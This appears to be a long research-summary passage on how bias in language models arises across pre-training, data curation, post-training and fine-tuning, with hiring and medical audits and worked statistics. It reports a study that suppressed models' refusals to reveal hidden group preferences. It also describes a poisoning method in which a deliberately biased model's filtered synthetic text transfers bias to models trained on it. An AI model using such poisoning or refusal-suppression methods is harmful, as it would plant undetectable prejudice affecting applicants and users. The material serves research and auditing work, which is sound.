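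Some of these patterns are hard to predict. The 2024 paper *Are Models Biased on Text without Gender-related Language?* lists sentences with a blank for a pronoun and no gendered words. Most of the models tested favoured a masculine pronoun for someone slowing a bike at an intersection and for someone wandering restlessly until dusk.

Researchers often measure an association between two words, u and v, with pointwise mutual information (PMI):

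PMI(u, v) = log₂ [ P(u, v) ÷ (P(u) × P(v)) ]

P(u) is the share of passages that contain u, and P(u, v) is the share that contain both words. If "immigrant" appears in 1,000 passages of a million-passage corpus and "crime" in 10,000, we would expect 1,000 × 10,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 10 passages to contain both by chance. If 40 do, the words appear together four times as often as expected, and the PMI is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Each additional bit doubles that ratio, and a PMI of zero means no association.

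Two words can have a high pointwise mutual information (PMI) even when the text is not prejudiced. "Pregnant" and "woman" have a high PMI because most people who become pregnant are women. An article rebutting the claim that immigrants commit more crime also raises the number of times "immigrants" and "crime" appear together as much as an article making the claim.

### When bias appears

*Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved partway through training. Most came from OLMo 2 and Pythia, two families of models whose developers also released the training text. The tests used pairs of sentences, such as a pair in the CrowS-Pairs set that contrasts "Old people can't learn new tricks" with the same remark about young people. The bias score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped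 sentence the higher probability, after an adjustment for length, so 50% should mean no overall preference.

In the version of OLMo 2 with a billion parameters (adjustable weights), the score rose most sharply during the first 6.82% of pre-training, then stayed roughly level through the rest of pre-training and the later stages. Much of the rise came even sooner. In a separate run from the same starting weights, the CrowS-Pairs score rose from 46% before training to 56% after 10,000 steps, about 0.5% of the way through.

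The model was learning to use language over the same period. Across sets of OLMo 2 checkpoints, the correlation between the CrowS-Pairs score and skill at predicting the last word of a story passage ranged from 0.89 to 0.96. Yahia and colleagues think both come from learning word patterns, since a model that learns enough of them to write fluently also learns the stereotyped ones.

They checked this against the pre-training text. For a pair that contrasts "lazy" with "diligent" in a sentence about Italy, they subtracted the PMI of "Italy" and "diligent" from the PMI of "Italy" and "lazy", counting words as together if they fell within 40 words of each other. After removing the effects of word frequency and sentence length, which can also affect the probabilities, they tested whether the model leaned further towards the stereotype on pairs where this difference was larger. There was no correlation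 before training, but from step 2,000 onwards it was positive and statistically significant for both model families and both sets of sentences.

A correlation between training text and bias doesn't establish that the text caused the bias. The clearest evidence on causation comes from changing the text. *Pythia* (2023), the paper that introduced the Pythia models, repeated the last 7% of training from a checkpoint 21 billion tokens before the end, using the same text in the same order but with feminine pronouns in place of masculine ones. Another version changed the last 21%. Measured gender bias fell at every model size, most clearly in the larger models, which started with more bias.

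So a bias that forms in the first few per cent of training can still change in the last few. The experiment is more useful as a test of cause than as a remedy, because no developer would want a corpus without the word "he". In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) made a narrower change in a newer model family, swapping pronouns only in documents that mention the professions in the test. Bias fell again, but their results also show that words appearing together are not the only cause.

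### What a different corpus changes

Yahia and colleagues compared 25 one-billion-parameter models that differed only in their data recipe (the sources, filters and proportions used to build the corpus). The overall profile of biases was similar across the models, and the differences followed no simple rule that would help a developer choose a corpus.

Removing Reddit brought the gender scores closer to 50% on two sets of sentence pairs, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, but moved the race scores in opposite directions on the two tests. Keeping only the top tenth of documents, as ranked by a quality filter, raised the CrowS-Pairs score by 3.70 percentage points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.85 points for another. A model trained on a mixture of two corpora, a quarter from the first and three-quarters from the second, scored 63.5% on StereoSet, higher than models trained on only the first (61.0%)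 or only the second (61.9%).

Some of this is probably noise. Yahia and colleagues also tested ten copies of a smaller Pythia model that differed only in the random seed, which sets chance elements of training such as the starting weights. The copies' overall CrowS-Pairs scores had a standard deviation of 1.21 points, so the difference between two such runs would have a standard deviation of about 1.7 points (1.21 × √2). By this rough measure, chance alone would often produce a fall of 1.85 points, and even the rise of 3.70 is only a little over two standard deviations.

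Scores for single types of bias are noisier still. Scores for physical appearance differed by 19 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring seeds, but that category has only 72 pairs, so the difference comes from about 14 pairs. A score of 50% also can't be taken as proof of neutrality. The untrained OLMo 2 model scored 21% on the religion pairs even though it had learned nothing about any group, so something in how the sentences are built must affect the result.

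Yahia and colleagues also looked for where in the models the stereotyped lean arises. They added noise to the model's internal signal for the group word, which weakened the lean, then restored the clean signal at one position and layer at a time to see how much of the lean returned. The same places mattered before and after post-training. A signal copied from the pre-trained model into its post-trained version restored the lean about as well as the post-trained model's own signal. Post-training changed the strength of the lean only modestly. For professions, it rose by 14.1% in OLMo 2 and fell by 8.9% in Llama 3.2. They conclude that developers need to deal with bias during pre-training and can't leave it to later stages.

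That conclusion goes further than the tests can support. The largest model had 13 billion parameters and the internal tracing used models with about one billion, far fewer than the leading commercial systems. More importantly, the tests did not involve decisions about applicants. A model can assign a higher probability to "lazy" than to "diligent" in a sentence about Italy and still approve an Italian's loan. The researchers also tried a test in which the model answers questions about people, but early checkpoints tended to pick the same answer letter whatever the question. *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring* (Wang, Shen and Thaler, 2026) tested hiring choices and found small demographic effects in pre-trained models and larger ones after later training. The pre-trained models also barely responded to qualifications.

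### Whom each curation step can remove

Developers curate the text they collect in several steps before training on it, and each step can remove writing by or about some people. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (van Oort, Brinkkemper and colleagues, 2026) describes this process in detail for a corpus meant mainly for a Dutch language model.

One Dutch pre-training corpus includes only text with a permissive licence. It excludes Reddit and most of the general web, partly because these can be full of discriminatory or outdated opinions. It also excludes Wikipedia, because its licence requires anyone who adapts the text to share the result on the same terms. Of the corpus's 36 billion Dutch tokens, 14 billion come from municipal council documents, and more come from parliament, the courts and government announcements. The main source of informal speech is 6 billion tokens of YouTube transcripts, machine-translated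 from English and Spanish. A model trained on this corpus will learn much more about how Dutch officials write about residents than about how residents describe themselves.

Licence checks narrowed the web portion further. About 2.8 billion Dutch tokens of web text had seemed to carry an open licence. The team checked websites by hand, starting with the largest, and kept only verified sites with more than 250,000 words, which left 37 million words. Personal blogs and the sites of small associations would rarely be long enough to qualify.

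Filters for language and quality come next. Software that scores how Dutch a document is may give dialect a low score and discard it, so van Oort and colleagues inspected borderline examples and adjusted the threshold for each collection. Some quality filters use simple rules, such as counting repeated lines or characters. Others use a classifier, a small model that ranks documents by their resemblance to examples its makers consider good. Either kind can remove text by people who write briefly, in a second language, or without much schooling, even though what they write about work, illness or debt may be worth keeping.

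Toxicity filters screen for abuse and sexual content. They have the most direct connection with social groups, because some of the words on their lists also appear in ordinary writing by and about minorities.

Deduplication removes copied documents from the training text. A common method breaks each document into short overlapping runs of words and drops one of any two documents that share most of them. This does not take authorship into account, but it changes how often words appear together in the text a model learns from. If 500 local news sites carry the same agency story about a crime by an immigrant, deduplication can reduce 500 joint appearances of "immigrant" and "crime" to one. It would do the same to a widely reprinted story about an immigrant who saved a child.

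The last step is mixing, in which developers decide how often to repeat each collection in the training text. The GPT-NL team rated every collection for risk and generally repeated the riskier ones less. They kept some old archives despite a lot of harmful content, because the archives also hold much of the country's history. If a group appears mainly in those archives, removing them would leave the model with very little text about the group, but keeping them means that most of that text was written a century ago.

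### What toxicity filters flag

Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026), in *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, ran four such filters on English sentences from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Two were word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual vocabulary. The other two, Dolma and HateBERT, classify each sentence as a whole. They then compared the results for sentences that mention different groups. The figures are the percentage of sentences that each filter flagged.

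| Group mentioned | Sexual-word list | Slur list | Dolma | HateBERT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisgender people | 48.5 | 5.7 | 23.0 | 0.1 |
| Transgender people | 76.8 | 3.5 | 20.5 | 0.1 |
| Men | 47.3 | 6.0 | 23.5 | 0.1 |
| Women | 61.4 | 6.0 | 25.5 | 0.2 |
| Central Americans | 99.3 | 0.2 | 8.1 | 0.4 |
| Western Europeans | 46.4 | 15.1 | 29.0 | 0.0 |

Nearly all the extra flags for transgender people, women and Central Americans come from the sexual-word list. A list like this rejects any text that contains one of its words, whatever the context. Stranisci and colleagues cite research by Jesse Dodge and others, who found that such lists remove harmless writing by gay and transgender people and by sex educators.

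Stranisci and colleagues calculated these percentages only on the 72,659 sentences that at least one of the four filters had flagged, so they do not mean that the list would delete 99% of web text about Central Americans. Percentages calculated this way can differ between groups even when a list flags the same share of each group's sentences. Suppose 1,000 sentences mention each of two groups, and the sexual-word list flags 100 in each. Other filters flag a further 100 sentences about the first group and none about the second. Among flagged sentences, the list's rate is then 50% for the first group and 100% for the second, although the first group lost twice as much text overall.

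The table shows some of this pattern. The slur list and Dolma flag sentences about Western Europeans much more often than those about Central Americans, which lowers the sexual-word list's share for Western Europeans. The audit therefore shows which filter is responsible for the flags on each group, but not how much of each group's text the filters remove. Measuring that would require the flag rate among all sentences that mention the group.

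Two linguistics students read 500 of the sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that a filter flagged. Dolma flagged a sentence explaining how a clinician examines a wart, and an annotator objected that removing it would lose useful health information. The sexual-word list cannot distinguish a film review that mentions a drag queen from an advert. However, the researchers deliberately chose many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed with one another, so the percentage for flagged text in general is probably different. The panel was also small, and the two students' agreement with each other was only moderate after adjusting for chance.

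Stranisci and colleagues found a similar pattern in guardrails, which are programs that screen prompts and answers while a model is in use. Meta's Llama-Guard flagged 38.1% of the sentences about transgender people and 21.5% of those about cisgender people. These rates come from the same preselected sentences, so the same caution applies. If the pattern holds up, it could affect a decision tool more than the training filters do, because a guardrail might block an applicant's own letter.

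Removing text that mentions a group could make a model either more or less prejudiced. If a filter removes abuse, hostile associations weaken. But suppose a group's name appears in 1,000 passages, 100 of which also contain "crime", and a filter removes 500 harmless passages about health and relationships. The passages containing "crime" then make up a fifth of those that mention the group instead of a tenth, and the PMI between the name and "crime" rises by one bit. Stranisci and colleagues did not train a model on the filtered text, so we can't tell from their audit which effect is larger.

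### Disease in the text and in the population

Medicine is a better area for checking what a model has learned, because health agencies publish each group's rates of many diseases. *Cross-Care* (Chen, Gallifant and colleagues, 2024) counted how often the names of 89 diseases appear near words for ethnic groups and genders in The Pile, the corpus used to train the Pythia models. White people were the ethnic group mentioned most often for 87 of the diseases, and Indigenous people were nearly always second from last. Yet for the 15 diseases with usable official figures, Indigenous people often had the highest rate.

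Chen and colleagues then had models score sentences such as "[Disease] patients are usually [group] in America" and ranked the groups for each disease by score. They compared rankings using Kendall's tau, which is based on how many pairs of groups two rankings put in the same order. It is 1 if the rankings agree on every pair, −1 if they disagree on every pair and around 0 if they are unrelated. For models trained only on The Pile, agreement with real prevalence was close to zero at every model size. Agreement with the corpus counts was usually better, particularly for gender, but still weak. For nearly every disease, the models ranked Hispanic people second from last, whereas Indigenous people were second from last in the corpus counts.

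Other models, including Llama 3 and Mistral, did no better. None had a tau above 0.35, and the median was −0.05. A Llama 2 model with extra pre-training on medical text was no closer to the real figures, and neither were versions with several kinds of post-training. The answers also depended on the language of the question. Llama and Mistral models leaned towards women in Chinese and towards men in French, which suggests that their answers did not reflect stable information about who gets ill.

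The comparison is less damning than it sounds because the test sentence is ambiguous. Suppose a disease affects 5% of 200 million white people and 10% of 3 million Indigenous people. It is twice as common among Indigenous people, but there are 10 million white patients and only 300,000 Indigenous ones. A model that ranks "patients are usually white" first would describe the patients correctly, but Chen and colleagues' measure would mark it wrong because it uses the rate within each group. Their corpus counts are also skewed by group size, since larger groups get more mentions whatever their health, and they include phrases such as "white blood cells" as mentions of white people. PMI would have corrected for group size but not for these false matches.

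Counts like these are rarely possible for commercial models, because their developers seldom publish the training text. *Seeds of Stereotypes* (2024) therefore compared GPT-4's answers with disease associations in public datasets that developers commonly use.

### A curated medical corpus

If biased web text were the main problem, a corpus of edited medical writing should help. For *Building Trust in Clinical LLMs*, Maslenkova, Christophe and colleagues (2025) built such a corpus, HC4, with 89 billion tokens from journal articles, abstracts, clinical guidelines and similar sources. They kept only English text licensed for commercial use and removed very short records and near-copies (1.85% of the documents were near-copies). They then trained three types of small model separately on HC4 and on equal amounts of text from each of two general corpora, SlimPajama and FineWeb, for nine models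 in all. They used three types so that differences between the corpora would not depend on one design.

Training on HC4 appeared to improve results on a test of tone, in which models completed the openings of Wikipedia passages about people and software classified their completions as positive, neutral or negative. The completions from models trained on HC4 were generally more neutral than the original passages when the person's ethnicity varied. They showed no significant shift in tone for either gender, while those from several of the models trained on general text did shift.

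The second test more closely resembled a decision. Maslenkova and colleagues took exam cases about patients in pain and made versions that stated the patient's ethnicity, gender or age, plus a neutral version that stated none of these. They measured the probability each model gave to prescribing each painkiller. Their score is the number of drugs that became significantly more probable than in the neutral version, minus the number that became significantly less probable. If naming a group made six opioids more probable and one less probable, the score would be +5.

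The patient's group affected the output of all nine models, and training on HC4 changed the pattern without removing it. Models trained on general text tended to make painkillers less probable for Black patients, and studies of human doctors have likewise found that Black patients get too little pain relief. Models trained on HC4 tended to make painkillers more probable for Black patients. Two of the three HC4 models also consistently favoured opioids for Native American and Middle Eastern patients. For elderly patients, HC4 models strongly disfavoured opioids, while the general models tended to favour pain relief. Overall, the HC4 models had the most over-prescription by ethnicity and less under-prescription than the others.

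It is hard to say which corpus was fairer. The score counts the drugs whose probability changed but ignores the size of each change, so six tiny changes outweigh one large one. The neutral version is only what the model produces when no group is mentioned, not a correct prescription. Most models made painkillers more probable for both men and women, which suggests that the added word itself had an effect. A difference from the neutral version also doesn't show how men and women compare with each other. The models had only 124 to 179 million parameters, and Maslenkova and colleagues suspect that larger ones would show less of this sensitivity.

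Even so, the two tests together give reason not to judge a corpus by the tone of what models trained on it write. The models that wrote most neutrally about ethnic groups also most often raised the probability of giving painkillers when a case named the patient's ethnicity.

### Has curation made decisions fairer?

Nobody has shown that changing the pre-training text makes a model's decisions fairer. The pronoun experiments show that changing the text can change a model's bias, but they measured only which pronoun or sentence the model gave a higher probability. Yahia and colleagues' recipes moved similar scores by a few points in no consistent direction. HC4 is the only one of these corpora that researchers tested on something like a decision, and training on it replaced one set of differences between groups with another. The GPT-NL team selected sources partly to reduce bias, but reported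 no test of whether a model trained on them treats anyone differently.

*Position* (Biderman et al., 2026), a paper calling for more research on the training process, points out that no theory yet predicts which change to the data would produce a chosen change in bias. Developers have to train a model on a corpus and then measure its bias. This is extremely expensive for a large model, which helps to explain why the experiments use small ones.

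Curation can still remove abuse and private information, and a documented corpus lets outsiders investigate problems that they could otherwise only suspect. Bender and colleagues' 2021 case for documenting datasets still holds despite these results. But a bank should not accept "we trained it on carefully chosen text" as evidence that a tool lends fairly. It would need to compare the decisions of two models that differ only in their curation, each trained with several random seeds, on the same loan files with known repayment outcomes. Even that would answer the question only for the pre-trained model, and hardly any bank would use one before the developer had trained it further.

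## What fine-tuning and later training change

Employers and banks use models that developers have trained extensively after pre-training, and some then fine-tune these models on their own files. In hiring audits, recent models do not favour White-sounding names as an older model did, and many slightly disfavour them. Later training is a likely reason for this change. But researchers still find old stereotypes in post-trained models when they test something other than names.

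### What each kind of training rewards

Post-training usually begins with supervised fine-tuning. People, or another model, write good answers to many prompts, and training makes those answers more probable. The penalty is the same as in pre-training, −log P(text), but the text now consists of answers chosen for the purpose. If those answers treat groups even-handedly, the model learns to do so on similar prompts.

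Preference training rewards answers that raters like. A rater sees two answers to one prompt and picks the better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns from these choices to give each answer a score, r, so that

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If raters prefer an even-handed answer to a stereotyped one nine times in ten, the two scores differ by ln 9, or about 2.2. Training then pushes the model towards high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from where it started. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the reward model but aims at the same balance, and in theory the best balance is

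new probability ∝ old probability × e^(r/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a model gives the stereotyped answer 80% of the time and β is 0.5. The even-handed answer gains by a factor of e^(2.2/0.5), about 81, which takes it from 20% to 95%. The old probability is still in the formula, though. On a prompt where raters would score both answers the same, the model keeps its 80%. Real training on some prompts also changes answers to others, so the formula doesn't prove that the stereotype survives elsewhere. It does show that nothing in the reward requires the stereotype to go.

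Some developers add a training stage that rewards answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems. The reward doesn't depend on whether the model's output contains stereotypes.

When an organisation fine-tunes a model on its own records, it trains the model to predict its managers' past decisions. For each old application, training adjusts the model to make the recorded decision more probable. The organisation can adjust every weight or, to use less computation, train only a small set of added weights, a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA).

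### Fine-tuning on past decisions

Deleting group labels from hiring records does not stop a model from learning the managers' preference for one group. Suppose an employer has 1,000 old applications, 500 from each of two equally qualified groups, a and b. Its managers hired 40% of group a and 20% of group b. The employer deletes names and every mention of the group before fine-tuning. However, 80% of group a's CVs mention a rugby club, compared with 20% of group b's, so the model can learn to favour CVs that mention rugby even though the managers never cared about it.

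| | Group a | Group b | Hired | Share hired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV mentions rugby | 400 | 100 | 160 + 20 = 180 | 36% |
| CV does not | 100 | 400 | 40 + 80 = 120 | 24% |

A model that predicts these decisions as accurately as it can will give rugby players a 36% chance and everyone else 24%. The average score is then 33.6% in group a and 26.4% in group b. This looks like progress because the gap has shrunk from 20 points to about 7.

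However, employers tend to rank applicants and take the top of the list. If the employer again hires 300 people, all of them will come from the 500 CVs that mention rugby. About 240 will be from group a (48% of that group) and 60 from group b (12%). The selection-rate gap grows from 20 points to 36, and the impact ratio falls from 0.5 to 0.25. A correspondence audit that changed only the names could miss this gap entirely.

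A conventional model would learn the same thing if its table had a column for rugby, but an LLM can learn it directly from the CV. More records from the same managers wouldn't help, since they would only make the estimates of 36% and 24% more precise.

### Fourteen models screen the same applicants

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, tested models as their developers supply them, with no fine-tuning on an employer's records. The researchers wrote four pairs of applications for each of about 6,000 real advertisements for entry-level US jobs, 24,024 pairs in all. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White one. The researchers prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" on whether to advance the applicant to a phone screen.

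The callback gap depends only on pairs in which the two applicants got different answers. Out of 24,024 pairs, GPT-3.5-turbo, released in May 2023, advanced only the White-named applicant in 953 and only the Black-named applicant in 443. That is a gap of 2.12 percentage points, somewhat larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among large US employers. If race made no difference, the 1,396 pairs with different answers should divide about evenly, and either count would rarely differ from 698 by more than 40 by chance.

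In the table, a positive gap favours White-named applicants or men. The letters "n.s." mark gaps small enough to be chance.

| Model | Advanced, race test | Race gap (points) | Only White / only Black name advanced | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 91% | +2.12 | 953 / 443 | +1.92 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 25% | −0.35 n.s. | 1,099 / 1,183 | −5.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 48% | −0.61 | 381 / 527 | −1.85 |
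| Llama-3.1-8B | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 / 2,183 | −0.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 46% | −0.70 | 404 / 571 | −0.41 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 52% | −0.16 n.s. | 428 / 467 | −0.53 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 40% | −0.37 | 926 / 1,016 | −0.03 n.s. |
| GPT-oss-120b | 13% | −0.16 n.s. | 1,382 / 1,421 | −0.68 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 44% | −1.04 | 985 / 1,234 | −2.12 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | 58% | −0.40 | 786 / 881 | not reported |
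| Qwen3.5-397B | 49% | −1.04 | 543 / 792 | −0.63 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 78% | −0.14 n.s. | 871 / 904 | +0.11 n.s. |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53% | −0.67 | 193 / 354 | −0.18 |
| GLM-5.1 | 65% | −1.60 | 511 / 895 | −0.67 |

Of the thirteen later models, nine favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points, four showed no clear gap, and none favoured White names. The results for Gemini and Grok are weak evidence, because one or two results of that size could easily occur by chance across fourteen tests. There was a similar shift for gender, tested on 48,048 pairs per model. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested favoured women and two showed no gap.

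Most of these gaps are small by the four-fifths standard. GPT-3.5-turbo advanced roughly 92% of White-named applicants and 90% of Black-named ones, a ratio of 0.98. The exception is Claude 3 Haiku, which advanced about 28% of women and 22% of men, for a ratio of 0.79, just below the 0.8 threshold.

Names can change individual answers even when the race gap is near zero. GPT-5.4-mini has no clear race gap, yet changing the name changed its answer in 1,775 pairs (7.4%), compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. The newer model's changes favored White and Black names about equally often. Some of these changes may have nothing to do with race, since any change of wording can tip a borderline case. Pairs with two White names or two Black names would have shown how often that happens, but the audit didn't include any.

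### Is later training the cause?

Gao and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5-turbo repeated a preference in its pre-training text, that post-training overcorrected for it in the next generation, and that developers have since moved their models closer to neutral. OpenAI's models fit this explanation, going from +2.12 to −0.61 to −0.14.

The audit by Gao and colleagues can't establish that later training caused the difference between model generations, because developers also changed the training text, the size of the models and much else. The audit didn't compare any model with an earlier version of the same model. The only earlier model it included was from 2023 and advanced 91% of applicants, so that model may have been unusual in other ways.

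The task was also far from real screening. The model was given the firm, job title, location and date but no job description, and could reply with only one word. For the GPT-5 family, Gao and colleagues switched off reasoning, the working-out that some models do before they answer, so an employer who leaves it on may get different decisions. GPT-oss-120b advanced 13% of applicants in the race test and 45% in the gender test under the same instructions, so something else in the set-up affects its decisions more than it should.

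A better test is to compare copies of one model from different stages of its training. Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026) did this in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, using OLMo 3, whose developer publishes a copy from each stage. They asked each copy for short stories about people in 15 occupations, without stating the person's gender, and recorded whether the model wrote about a man or a woman. Compared with the pre-trained model, the odds that the story was about a woman were 2.31 times as high after supervised fine-tuning, 2.77 times after DPO and 3.14 times after training on tasks with checkable answers. Odds 3.14 times as high would raise the share of an occupation's stories that are about women from 50% to 76%, or from 5% to 14%.

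Stereotypes about which jobs women do remained after this shift. Carpenters and mechanics were still the least likely to be women, and secretaries and nurses the most likely. Simple word counts in the fine-tuning examples do not explain the shift, since words for women were only 7.7% more common than words for men, and most mentions of the 15 occupations referred to men.

The first jump is less certain than it looks, because some of the 2.31 may come from a change of prompt. Gadhia and colleagues gave the pre-trained model the opening of a story to continue, since it doesn't follow instructions well, but gave the later copies a direct request. The three later copies shared a prompt, but the confidence intervals around their figures overlap heavily, so the steady increase from stage to stage may be noise. In a wider check, the pre-trained model already wrote about women more often than US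 employment figures would suggest for nearly all the occupations. Later training therefore didn't create that tendency, though it seems to have strengthened it.

Employers need decisions rather than stories like these. In hiring tests by Wang, Shen and Thaler, demographic effects grew after pre-training. This suggests that the training that made the models useful for hiring may also have made them respond to applicants' demographics.

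### Changed answers and old associations

Many researchers think later training changes a model's answers more than its underlying associations. Yahia and colleagues traced models' internal signals and found the same ones at work before and after post-training. This supports the explanation, but they tested only small models on benchmark sentences. If the explanation is right, a post-trained model should look fair on questions like those used in post-training, but stereotypes should reappear on other kinds of questions.

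Two studies found that later training partly reduces bias in language models. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Completions from nearly all the pre-trained models favoured the in-group and disparaged others, but this was true of only some of the models with later training. According to Gadhia and colleagues, *How far can bias go?*, a 2024 paper on an earlier OLMo model, found that instruction training reduced gender disparities but left occupational stereotypes in place.

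#### Dialect

In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) gave models short texts in African American English or standard American English and asked about the writer. The prompt didn't mention race. In one version the two texts had the same meaning, for example "I be so happy" and "I am so happy".

The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical trials where the defendant's text was the only evidence, they convicted 68.7% of the time when the text was in African American English and 62.1% when it was in standard English. They also chose a death sentence over life imprisonment more often when the text was in African American English (27.7% compared with 22.8%).

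Hofmann and colleagues compared GPT-3 with GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. They rated the adjectives that each model linked most strongly with Black people, on a scale from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive). When the prompt named the group, the average rose from −0.22 for GPT-3 to 1.05 for GPT-3.5. When only the dialect signalled the group, the average stayed about as negative, moving from −1.15 to −1.03, a change that could be due to chance.

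This striking contrast may not be due to human feedback alone, because GPT-3.5 also differed from GPT-3 in other ways. Every model in the experiment is now several generations old, so the conviction rates can't be taken to describe a current tool. The experiment is more useful as a guide to what to test. The warehouse worker's letter to the bank is written in the worker's dialect, and an auditor who changes only the name at the bottom will not find out whether the model penalizes that dialect.

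#### Associations and choices between people

Asking a model to sort words can also bring out associations that it would reject if asked directly. Bai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models*, adapted a psychological test for this purpose, and the journal PNAS published their work in 2025 as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*. A prompt might list words about weddings and offices and ask the model to write "Julia" or "Ben" after each. The score is

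bias = (share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype) + (share of Ben's words that fit) − 1

If five of Julia's seven words are about weddings and five of Ben's seven are about offices, the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. A score of zero means no lean. Bai and colleagues tested eight models, all trained with human feedback, and found stereotyped associations for 19 of 21 stereotypes. GPT-4, for example, attached "black" to all eight unpleasant words on a list and "white" to all eight pleasant ones. But GPT-4 also did very well on standard bias tests. On one of them, it correctly answered that it lacked the information for 98% of the ambiguous questions.

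Bai and colleagues then asked GPT-4 to write short profiles of two job candidates, one Black and one White, and to recommend one for an executive post and the other for a secretarial post. It tended to recommend the White candidate for the executive post. Much of the difference went away when they asked about one person at a time, with a yes-or-no answer. For favourable roles, GPT-4's yes ratio was 0.97 for members of marginalised groups and 0.93 for others. For unfavourable roles, the ratios were 0.85 and 0.59, so some of the difference remained, with GPT-4 accepting members of marginalised groups for the worse jobs more often than others.

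The fourteen-model audit used the one-at-a-time, favourable question on which GPT-4 looked fairest, so an employer who asks a model to choose between shortlisted candidates may see a bias that the audit would not detect. However, the comparison task forces an answer that disadvantages someone, and Bai and colleagues designed their tasks to bring out stereotypes. They also had no versions of these models from before post-training, so their results show the bias that remained afterwards but not how post-training changed it.

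*Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) compares the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 before and after post-training. When the model was asked directly whether "black" goes with guilt, weapons or unpleasant traits, the share of answers that agreed fell from 49.6% to 8.13%. But when it was asked to match "black" or "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", the stereotyped share rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with the 50% expected of an even-handed model.

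Sun and colleagues' explanation is that the post-trained model does not detect that these prompts concern race, so its trained caution is not triggered. In a smaller Llama 3 model, the post-trained version represented "black" in these prompts mostly as a colour, while the pre-trained version represented it about equally as a colour and a race.

The result is less alarming if the model takes "black" to be a colour, because the test then only partly measures racial bias. English links the colour black with unpleasant things for reasons that need not involve people. A prompt that made the colour meaning explicit produced nearly the same figure, 93.6%. When Sun and colleagues used names such as DeShawn and Jake instead, the stereotyped share was 38.5%, meaning the model leaned against the stereotype. Names are what appear on applications, and this result points the same way as the hiring audit.

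#### Refusals

Refusals can also hide preferences. In *Silenced Biases*, Himelstein, LeVi and colleagues (2025) asked models to pick which of ten groups was most likely to fill some role, good or bad. Post-trained models often decline to answer such questions. When the researchers suppressed the refusals in ten openly available models, every model picked some groups far more often than others, and one disproportionately chose Muslims for a question about terrorism. A test that counts each refusal as a fair answer would not detect these preferences.

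A model's answer when forced to choose is weak evidence of how it would treat a real applicant with a full file. But a lender can't rely on a model's trained tendency to refuse, even if its refusal rate is high, because a decision tool has to return a score for every case.

#### How well the explanation holds up

These experiments support the view that stereotypes survive later training, but the idea that this training changes answers more than associations can't fully explain the results. Hiding a preference for White names would bring the gap down towards zero, but it wouldn't produce a preference for Black names. Gadhia and colleagues' stories suggest that later training may also add a general shift in favour of a group without removing the older pattern. In those stories, women became more common in every occupation, but carpenters were still mostly men.

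If so, one tool could favour an applicant because of their name and mark the same applicant down for the way they write. An auditor could check for this by testing each letter in all four combinations of two dialects and two names.

### Bias in synthetic training text

Developers increasingly train models on text that other models wrote, and removing prejudiced text first may not keep bias out of the new model. In *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data*, Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) had a deliberately biased model write stories and computer code, then discarded every text that mentioned the targeted group, even indirectly. Models fine-tuned on the remaining text still became more biased against that group.

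The models were tested on questions, such as who probably committed a crime, that lacked the information needed for an answer, so the correct reply was "unknown". The bias score rises when a model guesses and its guesses follow the stereotype. After training on the stories, the score rose by an average of 25.2, 19.5 and 16.4 points in three model families. These are the highest values reached during training, so they slightly overstate the effect. The change was also specific, since in one model the score for Muslims rose by 31.7 points while the average for other religions fell by 3.0, and scores on general tests of reasoning and coding hardly moved.

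Training a model on stories written by a biased model can change what it says about a group, even if the stories never mention that group. Cho and colleagues think the biased model leaves faint statistical traces across thousands of word choices, and that these add up during training. Consistent with this, the transfer was much stronger when the two models came from the same family, and maths solutions, which leave little freedom in wording, carried no meaningful bias.

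When a normal model wrote the stories and code, fine-tuning on them slightly reduced bias. The danger is therefore tampering or a badly flawed source model. An organisation that buys training text needs to know which model wrote it, and it can't find out by reading the text. A statistical screen flagged 15 of 24 contaminated datasets and none of 12 clean ones, but whoever runs it has to know which stereotype to look for. The experiments used only supervised fine-tuning, on models of up to 32 billion parameters, and none involved decisions about applicants.

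### Training on name-swapped examples

An employer who finds that a tool favors names from one group can try to remove the bias with further training. One method, counterfactual data augmentation, adds a copy of each training example with a name from the other group and the same recorded decision.

For the employer with 1,000 old applications, 40% of those with group a's names led to a job, compared with 20% of those with group b's. After swapping, group a's names appear on their own 500 applications, 200 of which led to a job, and on copies of group b's 500 applications, 100 of which did. That makes 300 out of 1,000, and the total for group b's names is the same. The name therefore no longer predicts who was hired, so training on this data does not reward the model for using it.

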